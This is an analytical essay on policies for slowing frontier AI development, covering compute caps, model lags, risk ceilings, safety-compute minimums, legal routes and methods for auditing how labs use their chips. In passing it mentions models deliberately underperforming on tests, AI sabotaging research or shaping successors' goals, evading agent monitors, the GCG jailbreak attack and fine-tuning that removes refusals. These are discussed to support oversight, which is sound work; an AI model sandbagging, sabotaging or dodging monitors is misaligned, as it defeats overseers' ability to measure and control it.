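*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes limits on research compute that change over time, along with a tax on deploying models above a certain capability. A limit imposed late might have to be severe. Suppose Gan's lab keeps 50 percent of its compute in capability research until it is halfway to the endpoint. To finish at month 30, it would then have to cut that share to about 0.9 percent. The second half would take 15 months, and the lab would have dangerous models throughout.

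The regulator would also have to know when the lab was halfway. The AI Futures Project suggests tracking capability with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, including tests that companies haven't seen. A company might train its models to do badly on those tests. The group thinks auditors could probably detect this, for instance by training the model further on the tested tasks and checking whether its scores jump.

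### Limiting which models do the research

A model lag, which makes a lab use an older model instead of its newest one, causes more of its delay later, when progress is faster. A nine-month-old model is almost as good as the newest one when progress is slow, but far behind when progress is fast, so having to use it slows the lab much more. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself therefore have less reason to oppose the rule, since on their view it would cause little delay.

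The lag also postpones when an AI could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. And it lets the public use a model before the lab uses it to help develop the next one, which gives society some time to respond. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, Amodei wants a law of this kind, but with a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own experiment uses 14 days.

A lag has practical problems. Auditors would need to decide which uses of a model count as AI research. Labs also often keep training a model after its release, so it isn't obvious when the nine months begin. The rule wouldn't by itself increase safety research, though a government could combine it with a minimum share for safety.

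In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026, posting as elifland and romeo) judge compute caps to be about as good as lags or slightly better. Ideally they would use both, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag has more lasting effects. This differs from the August advice to choose one. Their view is tentative, and they would support whichever rule was clearly more feasible.

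### Limiting the risk itself

Slowing a lab down does not necessarily make it safer. Under a risk ceiling, independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how much danger a company will create over a coming period, and the government would compare the average estimate with a legal limit. The company could comply in whatever way worked best, including steps that would not count toward a compute minimum, such as choosing a less efficient but more understandable design, monitoring its agents more heavily, or withdrawing a model that had misbehaved.

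The AI Futures Project admits that the 1 percent monthly risk in its example is enormously high. By comparison, US aviation rules allow about a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. But the group aims to reduce the chance of takeover in its worked example from 75 percent to about 40 percent.

Competent assessors might not exist, and companies would press whoever did the job for lenient estimates. A monthly limit also gives a company little reason to pay for research that helps only years later. A hostile government could use a subjective estimate to punish a company it disliked. That would be harder with a compute cap, because the same figure applies to everyone.

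### When a government can promise both safety and a deadline

A government may want to promise that danger will stay below a ceiling and that no capability will arrive too late. In Gan's scenario, the combined hazard from the three leading companies must stay at or below about 4.9 percent a month, and no capability may arrive more than 12 months late. A lab that would take 18 months to reach a capability at full speed therefore has up to 30 months to reach it.

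Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so the lab's research must halve the danger 5.8 times. In Gan's baseline, a lab that put all of its compute into safety research would need 2.9 months for each halving, or about 17 months in total. That fits within the 30-month limit. But if safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no rule could meet both the ceiling and the time limit.

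Meeting this minimum isn't enough, because a lab also needs compute to build the model. Gan offers a plan that works if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. The lab uses all its compute for safety research for 12 months, then follows its original development path a year late. By then it has more chips, so development takes only an eighth of them and the rest go to safety. At 69 percent productivity, the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent.

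Customers would get nothing for 30 months. They would lose only 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years, because the lab has so much more compute later, but few companies could survive that long without sales. If the government could be sure that safety research was as productive as Gan assumes, the lab could spend 7.5 months on safety alone and then use 39 percent of its compute to serve customers. Customers would then lose 4 percent of the services they would have received over five years, but still about half of those in the first two years.

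Nobody knows how productive safety research is, so any rule leaves something uncertain. A risk ceiling leaves the length of the delay uncertain. Gan's ceiling causes a delay of 25 months if safety research is half as productive as assumed, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. With compute minimums, the lab finishes at month 30 regardless of productivity, but the risk varies. If safety research achieved nothing, the minimums would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, compared with 16.8 points for a model lag causing the same one-year delay.

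Gan also compared the rules across ten versions of how safety research might work, each starting from a 75 percent probability of catastrophe.

| Rule | Effect on the probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Compute minimums | 15 to 71 points lower |
| Pause, with freed compute going to safety research | 21 to 68 points lower |
| Model lag | from 12 points higher to 36 points lower |
| Risk ceiling | from 24 points higher to 74 points lower |

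In this comparison, the two rules that move compute into safety research early always help, which is a good argument for a minimum safety share despite its crude timing. The risk ceiling has the best single result but also the worst, because it can hold a lab back for a long time just when its models are most dangerous.

### What US law allows

The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require pacing now, with little preparation. A commenter on its post objected that no statute mentions compute allocation, training runs or capability caps. The objection is strong because courts have become wary of presidents who find large new powers in old laws, but it is stronger against some possible routes than others.

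The US Defense Production Act comes closest to allowing a government to require a minimum share. Section 101 lets the president require companies to fill national defence orders before others, and lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. The reader argues that Congress meant this power to make factories produce more, and that using it to make data centres do less would reverse that purpose.

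That is a good argument against using the act to cap capability research, but a weaker one against using it to require a modest safety share. The government could, for example, order AI-run searches for flaws in military software, and a lab would have to fill that order first. But the government would have to pay for the work, and the lab could use chips that had been serving customers and continue its capability research. Congress also grants these powers for limited periods.

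In 2023, President Biden used another part of the act to make companies report large training runs, a much milder requirement than an order to stop. President Trump revoked the reporting order in January 2025.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act looks less promising. It covers threats that come largely from abroad and property in which foreigners have an interest, and an American lab's research budget does not fit that description well. The Supreme Court also held 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the act does not authorise tariffs.

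Export licences give the government more practical leverage. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. The department can attach conditions to licences, and giving controlled technology to a foreign employee in the United States can count as an export. A company could challenge a condition that it reserve a quarter of its compute for safety, since that would have little to do with exports, but it might prefer to comply if it needs the licence quickly.

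A reasonable estimate is that an agency needs 12 to 24 months to write an ordinary rule. Rules under the Defense Production Act or export control law could be faster, because both laws exempt them from most of the usual procedure. For these routes, the doubt about legal authority is a bigger obstacle than the timetable.

A new act of Congress would settle the question of authority. One reader expects four to six years from the start of the process to an enforceable rule. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law about eight months after Enron's collapse, and the Dodd-Frank Act 22 months after Lehman Brothers failed. Another replied that in an emergency Congress can pass a law within days, as it did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Congress could also write the percentages into the act, leaving an agency less to decide. Legislators would move much faster if someone had already drafted the bill.

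### California's bill

States have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate frontier developers, and both exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Lawfare. Neither law requires developers to devote a minimum share of their compute to safety. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies start by putting their compute figures in the safety framework that SB 53 requires. But the maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, far less than the $0.8 billion a year that the company in the earlier example could save by ignoring its promise.

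On 8 December 2026 California legislators introduced two further bills, AB 1 (the ASSURE Act) and SB 27 (the Keeping Human Control of AI Act). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that SB 27 comes close to the AI Futures Project's ideas. They support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors. From 1 April 2027 the bill would cap the share of compute that a very large developer may use for frontier R&D, including training, experiments and running AI agents. After last changing a model's weights, the developer would also have to wait before using the model for such research. During the wait, the company could still serve the model to customers, evaluate it and use it for safety and security.

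The bill covers developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier R&D in the past 12 months and have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations. Anthropic clearly qualifies, since at least $6.5 billion of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Smaller developers such as Minimax and Z.ai would probably fall below the spending threshold if they spent as much on compute as they did in 2025.

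The April date is ambitious. An ordinary California law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. To start earlier, the bill would have to pass as an urgency measure, which requires a two-thirds vote in each house. Companies could also sue, and Congress could override the state.

Neither of SB 27's two pacing rules sets a minimum for safety research. A company could meet the cap by using every freed chip to serve customers, as the last row of the first table shows.

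### Which rule could win support

Politicians may find compute limits the easiest to accept. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) explains that limits on inputs are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on. They also let AI enthusiasts argue for more products and less risky research. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move compute from R&D to inference, although Leicht notes that cynics might see this as convenient for a company better at distributing products than at making breakthroughs.

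Leicht mainly worries that such limits seem fairly easy to game. The AI Futures Project's examples, such as a customer who sends back training data, support him. He would combine input limits with safety standards that a lab must meet before going further, and with limits on how much progress it may make at a time. Each has different opponents. Safety standards impose direct requirements on companies, while limits on the pace of progress could appeal to people who dislike safety regulation but want society to have time to adapt. Leicht thinks pacing could also protect the industry, because politicians frightened by sudden progress might otherwise take control of it.

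The Institute for Progress (IFP), in Washington, would make the limits conditional. The government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous and set thresholds for them. A company would face incentives to move compute and staff elsewhere, for example to inference and new applications, only if it crossed a threshold. This should be easier to pass, since companies would give up nothing while the danger remains hypothetical. But safety research would get no extra compute in the early months, when it is most valuable in Gan's model.

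Leicht expects the government to try to slow AI at some point, perhaps after a serious incident. If nobody has prepared a good rule by then, he thinks politicians will choose a blunt one, such as shutting down a lab or making companies use all of their compute for customers. The second rule would stop labs from training stronger models, but it would also take away all the compute they now use for safety research.

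## Can outsiders check what compute is used for?

A minimum share, a cap or a waiting period works only if someone outside the company can find out how it used its chip-hours. Compute is at least easier to track than data or algorithms, because chips are physical objects, while data and algorithms are easy to copy and any number of people can use them at once. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why governments can monitor and control compute more easily. Advanced training is hard to hide because it takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Inspectors can count the chips and measure their speed. Governments can also keep chips from a particular buyer, which is much harder to do with an algorithm, and they have few companies to deal with because a handful dominate the main steps of chip production.

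Outsiders can use these properties to estimate how much compute is used, but not what it is used for. Suppose two teams each train a small model for a day on 100 chips. One trains its model to lie, to test whether a monitor can detect it. The other is testing a cheaper way to train the company's next product. The electricity use and most of the arithmetic could be the same. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among what outsiders could verify now or soon. That is fair for the amount, but to tell these two teams apart, an auditor needs their code, their data and some idea of what they hoped to learn.

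### A log of every job

The most detailed plan for getting that information is the verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD), a regular report by a company on how it used its compute, checked by an independent auditor. In Dean and Larsen's version, the company first records every job that runs on its chips in a database. Each entry gives the chip-hours, the chip type, the time and the person or account responsible.

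The other details depend on the job. For a research job, the company records the code and datasets, along with any jobs or AI agents the job started, so an auditor can trace everything that followed from one experiment. For customer requests, it records the model, the amount of text and whether the exchange later feeds into training. It also keeps the transcript, unless it has promised the customer not to retain any data. This exception protects privacy but leaves the auditor with less evidence of what those customers were doing.

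The company then converts its different chips to one unit, such as H100 equivalents. Suppose safety teams use 100,000 hours on old chips while capability teams use 900,000 hours on new ones. The safety share of this research is 10 percent in plain hours, 5.3 percent if a new chip counts as two old ones, and 4.3 percent if it counts as two and a half. The right ratio is debatable, because a new chip may be much faster at one kind of work and only slightly faster at another. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to publish the ratios they use. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn more generally that ambiguous accounting rules create loopholes.

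Next, AI systems and people sort the jobs into capability research and everything else, and the company estimates how much of its compute was idle. With the idle estimate, an auditor can check whether the logged jobs and idle time add up to the company's total compute. A company with a million chips has 336 million chip-hours to account for every two weeks. If its logged jobs and idle time add up to only 316 million, about 6 percent of its compute is unaccounted for.

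The result might look like the illustrative disclosure for Dean and Larsen's invented lab, which uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research, 19 percent for serving customers and 4 percent for each of two smaller categories, with 7 percent idle. These shares add up to 98 percent. The other 2 percent is customer traffic that the lab also uses for training. Dean and Larsen describe it in one place as part of the 19 percent, but the total reaches 100 only if it is counted separately. They also seem to add it to capability research, raising that share to 66 percent. A real report would need to settle how to count this traffic, since 2 percentage points is more than an eighth of what a 15 percent cap would allow.

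Dean and Larsen suggest publishing such a report every two weeks. It would explain the method, list any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve and estimate the error. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects that the company had classified as something other than capability research. The company would select these at random, with larger projects more likely to be selected.

If a tenth of the compute in that category went to capability research, there is a 96 percent chance that at least one of the 30 projects would be mislabelled. If only a fiftieth did, the chance is 45 percent for one report but over 99 percent across half a year of reports, each with a fresh sample. Readers would still have to recognise the mislabelled project from the company's description, so the auditor should compare the descriptions with the code.

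Published compute reports would not be worth much without an audit. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 public claims by 12 AI developers about their models and could directly verify only 21 percent of them from the information the developers had released. According to Lifland, the auditor of a compute report has to check both that the compute it can see was used as the company claims and that there is no compute it can't see.

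Both tasks matter even for rules that don't limit compute. If a law forbids a company from using its newest model for AI research for some months, the auditor must know that no chip in the company is running the model for that purpose. If a law requires monitoring of AI agents, the company could comply on the chips the auditor knows about and turn off the monitors on the others. Lifland therefore thinks nearly every plan for slowing AI, short of turning off the chips, depends on something like VCAD.

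### How a report can be wrong

A company may leave some of its compute out of the log. Engineers may have forgotten to connect a small data centre to the logging system, or someone may be hiding it. Finding the missing compute is mostly a matter of counting, which outsiders can do from other records, such as chip sales, rental bills and electricity use.

Work done on another organization's compute is harder to find, because the lab's log can be complete without including it. If a contractor generates training data on its own chips and sells the data to the lab, the lab's capability research benefits from compute that doesn't appear in the lab's report. This can happen without any deception, because a research manager may find it easier to buy data than to generate it once a cap makes internal chip-hours scarce.

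Mislabelling can also happen without anyone lying. A team that wants more chips has a reason to describe its project as safety research, and its manager has a reason to believe the description. Dean and Larsen want the report to state that the company isn't getting around the limits through outside compute or mislabelling. If false statements carried real penalties, as they do in financial accounts, the chief executive and board would want to check the claim themselves before signing. Their checks would help catch wishful thinking and conspiracies that the leadership doesn't know about, but would do little about executives who are willing to lie.

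Employees know what a project is for, which can't be learned by metering its compute. The AI Futures Project thinks that if the government imposed harsh enough penalties, interviews with protected whistleblowers might be enough to verify how a company divides its compute, though it would prefer auditors with nearly as much access as senior employees. What happened after OpenAI's 2023 pledge offers some support for relying on insiders. When Jan Leike, who co-led the alignment team, left the company, he wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for compute, and anonymous sources familiar with its work supplied the details. But these accounts came almost a year after the pledge.

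Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a binding limit would give companies a strong motive to cheat. They think additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6 percent even under such a limit. No company has yet been through an audit like this, so the figure comes from reasoning about how a company might cheat and how auditors could respond. Dean and Larsen published quickly because they consider the problem urgent, and say they are not very confident in any detail.

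If the error means 6 percent of a company's total compute, it matters far more for small shares than for large ones.

| What the company reports | What the true share could be |
|---|---|
| 5% for safety research | 0% |
| 25% for safety research | 19% |
| 15% for capability research | 21% |
| 5% for capability research | 11% |

A reported safety share of 5 percent could therefore be entirely fictitious, while a reported 25 percent would still guarantee a substantial amount of safety research. (If the error were instead 6 percent of each reported figure, it would hardly matter: the 5 percent would be at least 4.7 percent.)

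The same is true of limits on capability research. Using Gan's exponent of one half, a lab that secretly used 21 percent of its compute under a 15 percent cap would progress about 18 percent faster than intended. Under a 5 percent cap, a lab that used 11 percent would progress 48 percent faster. Stricter caps therefore need better auditing and give companies more reason to evade them.

### Research that serves both purposes

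Even perfect logs would not settle what counts as safety research. Two projects from Anthropic's 2026 experiments with automated researchers show why that question has no clear answer.

One project looked for ways to stop a model from agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs. This is safety research, because people can't oversee a model that tells them what they want to hear. But a model that points out an error in a customer's spreadsheet is also a better product. The other looked for ways a weak model could teach a stronger one, as people may one day have to teach models more capable than themselves. A lab could also use such methods to train models on problems for which it has few correct answers, which might make its next model more capable.

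Suppose a lab puts 5 percent of its compute into each project, 5 percent into safety research that doesn't improve capabilities, and 20 percent into ordinary capability research. How much safety research it appears to do depends on the rule for what counts as safety research.

| Rule for mixed projects | Safety research | Capability research |
|---|---|---|
| Count all mixed work as capability research | 5% | 30% |
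| Count it as safety, and have auditors estimate the spillover | 15% | 23.5% |
| Count it as safety if the lab publishes it | 15% | 20% |

The middle row assumes auditors judge that a unit of compute advances capability as much as 0.1 units of capability research in the sycophancy project and 0.6 units in the teaching project. The two projects therefore add 3.5 percentage points to the share of the lab's compute counted as capability research.

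Dean and Larsen propose counting all work that mixes safety and capability research as capability research. This rule suits a cap on capability research because a lab would gain little by renaming its projects. But if a minimum safety share used the same rule, the lab would get no credit for mixed projects, even those that safety researchers needed. The rule could therefore discourage companies from reducing risks, which Casper and colleagues argue accounting rules should not do.

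Estimating the spillover is fairer in principle. The AI Futures Project calls it a competitive alternative to its own preferred rule. Auditors would verify that the work was safety research, estimate what the company would gain by building the findings into its frontier models, and adjust the minimum accordingly. This estimate is difficult because the company knows far more than the auditor about what a finding is worth, and may learn its full value only years later. If the auditor had put the teaching project's spillover at 0.1 instead of 0.6, the lab's capability research would have come to 21 percent instead of 23.5.

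The AI Futures Project prefers to require publication, because an auditor then only has to check that the work is public. Suppose a lab spends $50 million of safety compute on a disguised capability project that might win it $200 million of business from its rivals if it kept the result secret. If the lab has to publish, its rivals can use the result too and keep their customers, so the lab has spent the $50 million without gaining their business.

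Publication works as a check only if it is prompt, since a lab that could wait a year would have a year's advantage. It removes the motive for disguising capability research as safety research, but safety research can still spill over into capabilities. If a method for teaching stronger models makes one lab's next model more capable, publishing the method could do the same for every other lab's. A government that wanted to slow the whole field might therefore accept publication as proof of good faith but still ask auditors to estimate the spillover.

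### What publication costs

The more a company has to publish, the less it will want to use its best code and algorithms in safety experiments, because rivals would see them. Its safety teams might then study small or outdated systems, and their results might not apply to larger, newer models. For instance, when Anthropic's researchers tried one of the best ideas from their automated agents on the company's production systems, the idea produced no clear improvement. If a publication rule discouraged such trials, a lab could publish many methods with little idea of which ones work in practice.

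The AI Futures Project proposes a compromise in which companies would publish the results of all work that counts towards the minimum. They would also publish the code, except for parts approved in advance as secret, such as code that reveals how a model is built. Safety researchers could ask auditors to let them withhold more in individual cases. The auditors would see the complete records and make sure that companies published any advance in capability.

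The group would start with a small minimum and adjust the rule before raising that minimum, partly because it is unsure of the best arrangement. The rule would still require judgement, since the auditors would have real discretion over the exceptions. They would mostly decide what a company may withhold, rather than assess the purpose of every project, and the company would have to justify withholding it.

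### Why safety scores cannot settle the matter

A regulator who looks at results instead of labels can't assume that better scores on safety tests mean a lab's safety research is working. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren and colleagues, compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with a measure of their general capability. Many of the safety scores rose closely with capability and training compute. A company could therefore raise them by training a stronger model in the usual way and present the improvement as progress on safety.

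Such scores would be more informative if they were corrected for capability. Suppose a lab's old model scores 60 on a safety test and its new one scores 70. If models as capable as the new one usually score 68, at most 2 of the 10 points are evidence that safety research raised the score beyond what greater capability would explain, and those 2 points could be noise.

If a test's scores rise with capability, it is a poor way to judge whether a company used its safety compute honestly. The test may still have some value, since a model that understands instructions better may really be safer to use. A test without this correlation would be more useful for checking compute use, though a company that knew the test could still train for it.

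### What cloud providers can see

Because labs rent many of their chips, auditors could start from the cloud provider's records instead of the company's own log. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud providers act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators, much as banks keep records and verify identities to prevent money laundering. Providers already collect data for billing and can probably work out how much compute a job used and whether it was a large training run or inference. They can't tell what data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data.

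An auditor can still catch some errors by comparing a lab's logs with its compute providers' bills. If a lab logs 310 million chip-hours at a provider that billed it for 336 million, the auditor knows to look for the missing 26 million in the lab's use of that provider. The provider has no obvious reason to understate the bill. Neither record shows whether the missing hours went to safety research.

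Internet traffic gives another clue. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that chips serving customers need a constant flow of traffic, whereas training usually draws on data stored nearby. So if a cluster runs inference all day but exchanges little data with the outside world, the lab is probably using it internally, perhaps to generate attempts for reinforcement learning. An auditor could use this to test a claim that 70 percent of a lab's compute serves customers.

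Provider records are weakest where the provider and the lab are the same company. Google and Meta supply compute to their own frontier labs, so there is no independent bill to compare with the log. Heim, Fist and colleagues want their rules to cover this internal supply, but the government would then have to check the provider too. A lab could also spread its work across several providers and countries, each of which would see only part of it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that this makes it harder to recognise training and to enforce identity checks on customers. Collecting provider data is still among the most practical measures, because much of the system already exists for billing and fraud detection.

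More monitoring also gives more people access to trade secrets and customers' data. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues would limit this by not monitoring small users and by relying on basic facts such as the number of chips and the hours they ran. An auditor can't tell from these facts what research was for, so checking the share of compute used for safety will require more intrusion than checking the size of a training run.

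### Measuring the chips themselves

Someone who doesn't trust the lab or its provider can try to get evidence from the hardware. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed checking compliance with rules on large training runs by having chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model being trained. Inspectors could later compare the snapshots with the company's account of the run. Manufacturers would have to build this feature into new chips. The comparison also would not settle whether the training was for safety, because safe and unsafe training can look nearly identical, as *A new model for compute center verification* notes in discussing the proposal.

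Work in 2026 concentrated on methods that could use existing chips. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) distinguishes training from inference using readings that chips already produce, such as power and temperature, so the measurement doesn't slow the computation down. But the readings come from the operator's own software, which could report false ones.

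In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. In a real audit, the probe would belong to the auditor. They made 930 five-second recordings of language models and other programs, and used them to build a classifier that separated training, inference and non-AI computing with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. Training is recognizable mainly because the chip regularly pauses to update the model's parameters, which never happens during inference. The test covered only one chip, so it is not yet known how well the method works on other types.

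A power meter for a whole building would be easier to install than a probe on every chip. When thousands of chips train one model, they repeat the same cycle of work together, so the building's power use rises and falls with each cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for finding this rhythm and tests it on simulated data. When the meter took at least two readings a second, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs that the operator had not tried to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Inspectors who tested 1,000 data centres that were not training models would get about ten false alarms, and would need a way to follow them up without accusing anyone.

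An operator could hide training from most short measurements, but over a full day the method caught at least 87 percent of such runs. Hiding small-scale training this way also took 93 to 267 percent more compute for the same result. At that rate, a lab would need roughly 39,000 to 73,000 chips to do in secret the training that 20,000 chips could do openly.

These methods can show that a lab's report is false. If a lab says it uses 70 percent of its compute for customers, but its chips spend half their time training, the report is wrong. The methods can also show whether chips reported as idle are in fact idle, which is useful because 7 percent of a lab's compute is more than enough to run a hidden research programme. But they can't confirm what share of compute goes to safety, because safety and capability research both use training and inference.

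Other researchers want to show that a data centre ran only the work it declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes doing this by monitoring the connection between a cluster and the outside world instead of individual chips. It deliberately does not address which work should be allowed or whether the declared work follows the rules. The method would solve much of the problem of unlogged compute, but it would not help detect mislabelled research.

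Heim, Fist and colleagues hope that confidential computing will eventually let a company prove a detailed fact about its work, such as which tests it ran on a model, without revealing anything else. For now, the technical tools "aren't ready to deploy", according to David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a review by a self-described non-expert who relied heavily on AI for the research.

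*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft, proposes preserving the evidence needed to judge what compute is used for by recording the data that enters and leaves a lab's servers. The lab would keep the records and give the inspector only a short code computed from each one, which would no longer match if anyone altered the record. The inspector could later choose records at random for automated analysis in a secure room at the lab, and only an agreed summary would leave the room. The draft argues that totals such as the share of compute used for training reveal too little, and that automated checks of what the work was for will always be hard to design and possible to fool.

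It proposes keeping the records and analysing them again as the software improves. That would suit mixed research well. If auditors learned two years later that a method for supervising strong models had made those models more capable, they could go back to the original experiments, correct the lab's reported safety share and look for similar projects they had misjudged.

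## Can public money, donations or taxes add safety compute?

Pledges and legal minimums would reassign chips to safety work inside frontier labs, and someone would have to verify that this had happened. Governments, charities and chip makers can avoid much of that problem by paying for compute for safety researchers outside the labs. They already do this, though the amounts are small compared with what the labs spend.

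### What outside researchers can get

The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which funds alignment research worldwide. It started in July 2025 with just over £15 million, and new partners have since raised the total to £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The first round drew more than 800 applications, of which 101 were shortlisted and 60 won grants. A project typically gets £50,000 to £1 million and may also get access to compute, according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.

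The grants pay for people as well as chips, and some projects need far more computing than others. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying the rules and incentives around AI systems, which probably takes few chips. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford want to make the outcome of training more predictable, and they have to train models of a reasonable size to test their method.

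NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, has made the largest gift of compute. On 14 October 2026 it pledged computing worth $50 million a year for five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Most of it will go to the wider research community, and the rest to Imperial College London and two new university labs, BOLD and SOFAIR, according to Times of Oman's *NVIDIA to invest USD 250 million in UK AI safety research* (2026). The researchers will get time on chips in British data centres, not cash. At the time of the announcement, NVIDIA had not chosen the cloud companies or settled the terms, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK* (2026).

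Those terms matter because the two labs also do other work. SOFAIR explores new open-source designs for AI, and BOLD aims to develop systems that learn more efficiently, according to the UK government's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper*. Dean and Larsen would count more efficient learning as capability research. NVIDIA has promised the compute for safety and security, so somebody will need to decide which of the labs' projects qualify. The planned research also includes work with NVIDIA's security products, OpenShell and Sentry.

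Two smaller offers suit modest projects. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, lets some safety researchers use a cluster of 80 A100 chips, an older NVIDIA model, according to its *CAIS Compute Cluster*. The Center has limited new outside access to researchers with AI safety grants from the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, according to its *Compute Cluster*, a page from when the cluster had 256 chips. In August 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab offered grants of up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its model fine-tuning service. The grants are only for safety research on open-weight models, according to the company's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026).

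| Provider | What it offers | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £27 million in total | Grants typically of £50,000 to £1 million, with compute for some |
| NVIDIA | Compute worth $50 million a year for five years | British research, on chips in British data centres |
| Center for AI Safety | A shared cluster of 80 A100 chips | Restricted outside access; jobs of up to 48 hours unless staff allow more |
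| Thinking Machines Lab | Up to $50,000 in Tinker credits per grant | Safety research on open-weight models |

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. NVIDIA's gift of $50 million a year equals 0.1 percent of that, or about nine hours of OpenAI's spending. The gift is fixed, while OpenAI's spending tripled in a year. If that growth slowed to 50 percent a year, the gift would equal 0.02 percent of OpenAI's compute spending in 2030.

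The pledge looks a little more substantial when measured in chips. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025. If it averaged about a million H100 equivalents that year, each cost about $16,000, so $50 million would rent roughly 3,000 of them for a year. That is a twelfth of the 36,000 that Anthropic seems to use for safety research. The pledge could cover fewer chips, since NVIDIA may value its gift at a higher price than OpenAI pays.

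### How far a small budget goes

Small amounts of compute have produced some influential safety research. The Center for AI Safety lists papers that its cluster supported. One introduced GCG, the attack that Howe and colleagues later used to compare attack with defence. Another showed that a few hundred dollars of extra training could make Meta's Llama 2 refuse fewer than 1 percent of harmful requests. Companies that release open-weight models badly needed to know this, and it took little money to find out.

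Anthropic's August 2026 alignment project used about 800 chip-hours for training. The Center's 80 A100s could do that training in about 30 hours if each does a third of the work of a newer chip. At the rate OpenAI seems to pay, a $50,000 grant would buy 27,000 chip-hours. Tinker may well cost several times more than chips rented in bulk, but the grant would still cover the same training with plenty of money left over.

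Small clusters are much less useful for studying how models form during pre-training. Repeating the training of GPT-3, a 2020 model, would keep all 80 of the Center's chips busy for many months. The cluster's rules would be a problem even sooner. Jobs normally stop after 48 hours, and the scheduler gives lower priority to those that need many chips, according to the Center for AI Safety's *New Project Approval Form*. These rules are sensible for sharing a small cluster, but they favour short experiments on finished models. If Carlsmith is right that researchers may one day have to compare many kinds of pre-training, outsiders will need far larger grants or access to someone else's supercomputer.

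### Public supercomputers

Governments already own machines of that size. Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has about 5,000 of NVIDIA's Grace Hopper chips, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Unveils New UK Partnerships at London Tech Week*. Each chip is roughly as fast as an H100, so Isambard-AI has more computing power than NVIDIA's annual gift would pay for and about a seventh of what Anthropic seems to use for safety research. It could do all the training in the August project in ten minutes.

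But safety researchers have to share Isambard with other users who have good claims to it. NVIDIA's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action* describes how the start-up Prima Mente is using its allocation to build a model for studying Alzheimer's and similar diseases. A panel that ranks proposals by scientific merit could reasonably place that project above safety research. The British government said in 2023 that its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, would have priority on the country's public AI machines. That priority helps government testers but not university groups working on alignment.

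The position is similar elsewhere. The US National AI Research Resource began as a pilot in January 2024, with computing from federal agencies and private companies. Researchers apply for time on it, and the first priorities included safe and trustworthy AI, health and the environment. The European Union's AI factories, centres built around public supercomputers, are meant largely for start-ups and smaller companies that want to develop AI products. Making safety one of several priorities protects it less than reserving a share of computing time would, because priorities can change in the next round of funding.

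A reserved share would not have to be large. A tenth of Isambard, or 500 chips, provides about 4.4 million chip-hours a year. Split equally, that would give each of the Alignment Project's 60 grantees 73,000 chip-hours, about 90 times what the August project used for training. This would be ample for most academic safety research and would leave nine tenths of the machine for its existing work.

Governments can also redirect machines quickly when they agree on the purpose. On 22 March 2020, eleven days after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, the White House announced the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium with the US Department of Energy and IBM. National laboratories, universities and companies offered time on their computers. Researchers applied through one website, and experts reviewed their proposals and matched them to suitable machines. The consortium grew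 to 43 members and supported more than 100 projects, including searches for molecules that might block the virus.

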